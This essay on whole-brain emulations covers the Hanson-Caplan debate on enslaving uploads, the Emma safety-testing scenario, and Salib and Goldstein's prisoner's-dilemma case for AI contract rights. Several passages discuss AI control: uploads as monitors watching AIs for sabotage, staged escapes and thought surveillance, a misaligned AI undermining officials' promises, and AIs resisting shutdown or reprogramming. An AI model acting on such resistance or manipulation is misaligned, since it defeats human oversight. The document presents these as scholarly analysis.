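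Caplan (2016) also argues that copying would give owners unusually good information about how hard their slaves can work. Without it, an owner has to guess at a quota, and a bad guess can lose him workers. In Caplan's example, an owner threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and then has to kill 90% of his workers. With ems, the owner could run a few dozen copies of one worker, make them work for their lives and see how much they produced. He could then demand as much from every other copy and torture any that fell short.

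Hanson points out in his book that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answered on Econlib that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, but slaves can't quit. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and produced a bomb quickly. However, Soviet spies had already supplied a detailed description of the American bomb, which weakens the example.

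Caplan doesn't believe that ems would be conscious, and thinks they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. He expects humans to be rich, and he thinks rebellion would be unlikely because owners would copy only docile people. But owners would have little need to threaten or torture workers who obeyed without complaint. If owners did need threats, the workers would presumably have wishes of their own.

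### The boss and the oarsman

Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* compares an emulation's owner to the boss of a galley. A boss who can see each oarsman can whip the ones who slack. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only the ship's arrival time, the weather affects it so much that an oarsman gains very little by rowing hard.

Suppose an oarsman is punished whenever his ship arrives late, which happens on 50% of voyages if he slacks and 48% if he rows hard. Rowing hard lowers his chance of punishment by only two percentage points, so it is worth it only if the punishment is more than 50 times as unpleasant as the effort. Even if he rowed hard, he would be punished on almost half of all voyages, so he might prefer to sabotage the ship.

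Hanson thinks that in most skilled jobs, workers notice things their bosses can't see, and bosses have to pay them extra to act on what they notice. Economists call this extra pay an "information rent". Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to detect. According to the research Hanson read, slaves who were craftsmen, or who worked in cities or households, received fewer beatings and more pay than field slaves, and some bought their freedom.

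He accepts that owners would know a great deal about an em's general abilities, but argues that copies would soon differ in training and experience, and that most information rents come from the details of a particular job. Caplan's argument still seems right for some work. If a thousand copies of the nurse answered the same helpline, their owner could compare them and quickly find a slacker. A copy who watched an AI for signs of sabotage would be much harder to check. If she reported seeing nothing, her owner couldn't tell whether she was honest, and a second copy sent to check on her might have the same grudge. So slavery would work worst for monitoring AIs, the job for which humans would most need loyal uploads.

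Faster uploads would also be harder to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, estimated that if a human owner checked on ordinary em workers once a day, the workers would experience about three or four years between checks. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. An upload running at five times human speed would experience only five days between checks, so early uploads would be easier to keep as slaves than Hanson's ems.

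### Debt instead of chains

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson orders the forms slavery has taken by how much the owner controls. In the harshest form, the owner dictates what slaves do and enforces it with pain, as on a plantation. Under looser arrangements, slaves keep part of what they earn, or owe a debt and choose their own jobs while they pay it off. Hanson expects debt to suit most em employers about as well as slavery would. An em short of money could also run more slowly instead of selling herself.

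He supports this by claiming that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and made up about 10% of the population in the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects the figure, which ranged across the Southern states from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. A society can evidently depend on slaves for most of its labour if the law allows it and the work is easy to supervise.

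Hanson also doubts that employers would want Caplan's docile workers. He cites personality research that groups docility with passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he asks Caplan to name any highly productive people who are.

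The first uploads would have some protection because scanning would kill the original person. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He expects them to be high earners at the peak of their careers in a world that forbids slavery, so they could insist on good terms before agreeing. Their copies would be less safe. Hanson admits that if the law later allowed slavery, one productive enslaved upload could supply copies for a whole industry.

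If an early upload cost $40,000 an hour, as the 2026 memo estimates, nobody would own her for her wages. Her owner would more likely be a laboratory that wanted to study her or a sponsor who wanted something only she could provide. Cheap ems might not be worth enslaving for their wages either. A commenter on Hanson's post calculated that if an em earned 0.1% more than her upkeep, spending 0.1% of that upkeep on guards would use up the profit.

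### A $10,000 offer

In 2017 Hanson and Caplan argued over whether people would see ems as human. In a survey from ten years earlier, people had given a robot a low score for experience. Hanson thought this was because they didn't expect it to feel pain, pleasure or rage, or to have desires or a personality. He expected ems to change people's minds quickly because they would be more articulate and expressive than most humans. He noted that people already see the most lifelike robots in the series *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica* as creatures they should avoid hurting, and he offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a similar survey including such characters would confirm this.

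Caplan declined the bet because he didn't trust any single paper on such a strange topic and disagreed with Hanson's reading of this one. A reader replied that if he thought the study was wrong, he should welcome a bet on a larger one. Caplan's better reason was that survey answers might be a poor guide to behaviour. He wrote that most people who endorse vegetarianism don't practise it, and he expected an even wider gap between what people say about ems and how they would treat them.

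Caplan offered to bet on laws instead. He predicted that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would never extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay Caplan immediately, and Caplan would owe Hanson if either prediction failed while both were alive.

Caplan might win these bets and still be wrong about uploads. A judge could rule that the nurse is the same person she was before the scan, so the amendment has protected her all along. That ruling would not require any legislature to extend protection to AIs.

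Another reader predicted the reverse of Caplan's hypocrisy. People would tell a survey that ems are just programs, but treat an em as a person after talking with one for a while. This seems likely for people who meet uploads. The nurse's daughter, for example, would hear a familiar voice every Sunday. But a technician deciding which idle files to erase might see only a serial number, and he would have more power over the nurse than her daughter would.

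### Asking about something nobody has met

People's current attitudes to AIs are weak evidence of how they would treat uploads. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Anthis and colleagues in which younger people saw AIs as more humanlike, worried more about language models suffering and thought sentient AIs more likely within a century. If they keep these views as they age, uploads could benefit, since today's young adults would be in charge by the late 2040s. But concern for a chatbot may not carry over to a copy of a dead nurse. Some people might feel much more for the nurse, while others might find her disturbing.

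Research on mind uploading often asks whether people approve of the procedure. Laakasuo and colleagues, for example, linked approval to Machiavellianism. But approving of uploading is different from wanting to treat uploads well. A devout person who thinks uploading is a sin might still be horrified if someone tortured an upload, and a manipulative person might approve of uploading because they want to own uploads.

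Survey answers about an imagined technology are most useful for comparisons. If researchers described the same mind to one group as a copied human brain and to another as a trained AI, the difference in sympathy would help show how much a human origin matters to people. They could also test whether mentioning that the upload has a living daughter increases sympathy. The overall level of sympathy is harder to interpret, because each person pictures something different and respondents give up nothing by being kind on a questionnaire. Support for an upload's right to keep running might fall sharply once people learned that running it could cost $350 million a year.

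Caplan's comparison with vegetarianism overlooks voting. Surveys may predict votes better than purchases, because a single vote, like a survey answer, requires almost no sacrifice. In 2018 Californians approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, though few of them were vegetarians. Voters might likewise ban the torture of uploads but still buy the cheapest products without asking who made them.

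### What safety testing would do to Emma

People who feared uploads might treat them worse than greedy employers would. The philosophers Bradley and Saad describe what a company might do to make an emulation safe. Their story is set in 2080, after AI disasters in the 2030s have led governments to ban larger AI models. A company called OpenMind creates Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she resembles the generic emulation that Schons expects to come first. After millions of subjective years of trial and error, she can think coherently, and OpenMind starts testing her for safety.

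| What OpenMind does | Why | How it wrongs Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Stages escapes and chances to kill her enemies | To learn how she would act if free | Deception |
| Erases beliefs it dislikes and changes her goals | To keep her aims acceptable | Brainwashing |
| Simulates betrayal and bereavement | To see whether her aims survive distress | Suffering |
| Monitors her thoughts constantly | To catch hidden plans | Surveillance |
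| Keeps her in a sealed laboratory and virtual worlds | To prevent escape | Confinement |
| Impairs her ability to seek power or improve herself | To limit the danger | Stunting |
| Deletes earlier versions of her | To get rid of the failures | Destruction |

Bradley and Saad also count as wrongs creating Emma for use, selling her labour without paying her and denying her any political voice, for a total of ten. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they can solve these problems, but they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or present Emma's treatment as typical.

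OpenMind puts Emma through about 10 million subjective years of one kind of testing in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would take about a million copies. An early laboratory could run far fewer, but it could still do everything in the table to a handful of uploads.

OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that it could make up for her suffering with plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they say they fear. Finally, OpenMind could train Emma to consent, but her consent would then result from the treatment it was supposed to justify.

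An upload of a particular person has an advantage here, because the nurse could consent before anyone had edited her brain. She could agree to staged tests, just as volunteers in drug trials agree that they may unknowingly receive a placebo. The agreement would limit the number of tests, ban simulated bereavements and give her the right to stop. Her consent would answer much of the objection to deceiving her, but it wouldn't justify editing her values, since an edited copy might no longer be able to want to stop.

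The tests could also make it impossible to reassure her. Suppose officials want to cut the power to her data centre and promise to restart her afterwards. If she has been through 200 staged emergencies, she may assume this is another and cooperate to pass. A misaligned AI with access to the laboratory's records could then show her the records of all 200, including the versions of her that failed. That would give her an excellent reason to doubt the officials' promise. If they had erased her memories of the tests, she would first learn about them from the AI.

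Psychologists who deceive volunteers usually explain the deception afterwards. A laboratory could do the same for uploads and pay them for their time. Explaining the deception would make later tests less convincing, but the AI would have no secret to reveal.

### How trade could prevent a war

The law could also give a mistreated mind something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats AIs as property. An owner whose AI shares 40% of their goals would prefer one that shares 80%, and will want to switch off or reprogram the first. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have reason to strike early.

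Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. In the invented scores below, the humans' result comes first.

| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs are peaceful, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. Humans should therefore attack whatever the AIs do, and the AIs should attack too. Threatening AIs with punishment changes little, because they already expect humans to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be shut down would help much on its own either, since humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful.

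One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract for peace would be worthless, because the victim of a breach wouldn't survive to sue. Smaller contracts could work. For example, humans might give an AI some computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, and both would gain. Each deal would also make future deals more valuable, and both sides would lose those deals if they went to war.

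Suppose continuing trade is worth an extra *V* to each side, but only if neither attacks. Peace then gives each side 3 + *V*. If a side thinks the other will be peaceful with probability *q*, it expects (3 + *V*)*q* from peace and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from attacking. Peace is better if *q* is greater than 1/*V*. When trade is worth 10, *q* only has to be above 10%. When it is worth 2, *q* has to be above 50%, and when it is worth 1 or less, trade can't prevent the war.

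In this simplified version, trade doesn't remove the danger completely. A side that is certain the other will attack should still attack, so each needs at least some trust in the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights wouldn't solve every problem. They also argue that rights make punishment effective, because an AI with a bank account can pay a fine and will want to avoid one.

### Does it work better for uploads?

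Uploads would find it easier than AIs to trust the law, because they would already know what a contract is and have seen courts enforce one. Humans might also find it easier to keep their promises to uploads, because some would have uploaded relatives and others would hope to be uploaded themselves. Voters who expected to be uploaded would have a selfish reason to protect existing uploads, but few could expect it if uploading stayed as expensive as the memo suggests.

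But uploads might have very little to sell. If AIs did almost all work more cheaply, ordinary trade with an upload would be worth far less than the cost of her hardware, and *V* would be close to zero. She would need savings or a guaranteed allowance of hardware, and the allowance would depend on the kind of promise that Salib and Goldstein consider fragile.

An upload's help could become very valuable during a conflict with AIs. An upload who knew which machines the AIs had taken over, or could tell officials what the AIs had offered her, might easily be worth $40,000 an hour. Humans would do well to offer her a contract that lasted beyond the emergency, since otherwise she would know they might stop paying as soon as they had won.

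Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for keeping the peace. Uploads could therefore own property and make contracts without voting, as corporations do, and nobody could win an election by copying herself. But Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among the wrongs done to Emma, and the nurse had a vote before her scan. Allowing one vote per original person would let the nurse keep her vote without giving extra votes to her copies.

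### Rights for uploads but not for AIs

If humans gave these rights only to uploads, uploads would have a reason to fear an AI victory. The nurse would have savings and a lease under human law, while the AI in the next rack would have neither, so she could no longer say that they were in the same position.

The AIs would still be in the prisoner's dilemma, so the risk of war between them and humans would remain. They would also have reason to see uploads as part of the human side and attack them early. An upload who had worked beside an AI for years and believed it could suffer might resent her own privileges. Giving AIs contract and property rights too would reduce that resentment and might prevent a war. But uploads would then have less to lose if the AIs won one, provided the AIs kept the same laws.

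A law for uploads alone would also need to define an upload. A faithful emulation of the nurse is an easy case if the laboratory kept the records of her scan. A compressed network trained to behave like her is much harder, and so is a composite like Emma. AIs would have an incentive to pass as uploads, and companies would have one to register uploads as AIs so they could own them. If courts protected only perfect copies, someone could make an upload his property by editing her slightly, but protecting anything that claimed to be a person would include AIs trained to make that claim.

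It would be safest to settle whether uploads are legal persons before anyone is scanned. AIs will probably come first, so courts may have spent decades treating every program as property by the time the first person is uploaded. The upload would then have to sue for freedom while running on a computer in its owner's building. Before the scan, the person being uploaded is a legal person who can hire a lawyer, put money in a trust for the upload's hardware and refuse to go ahead until the law recognises the upload as a person.
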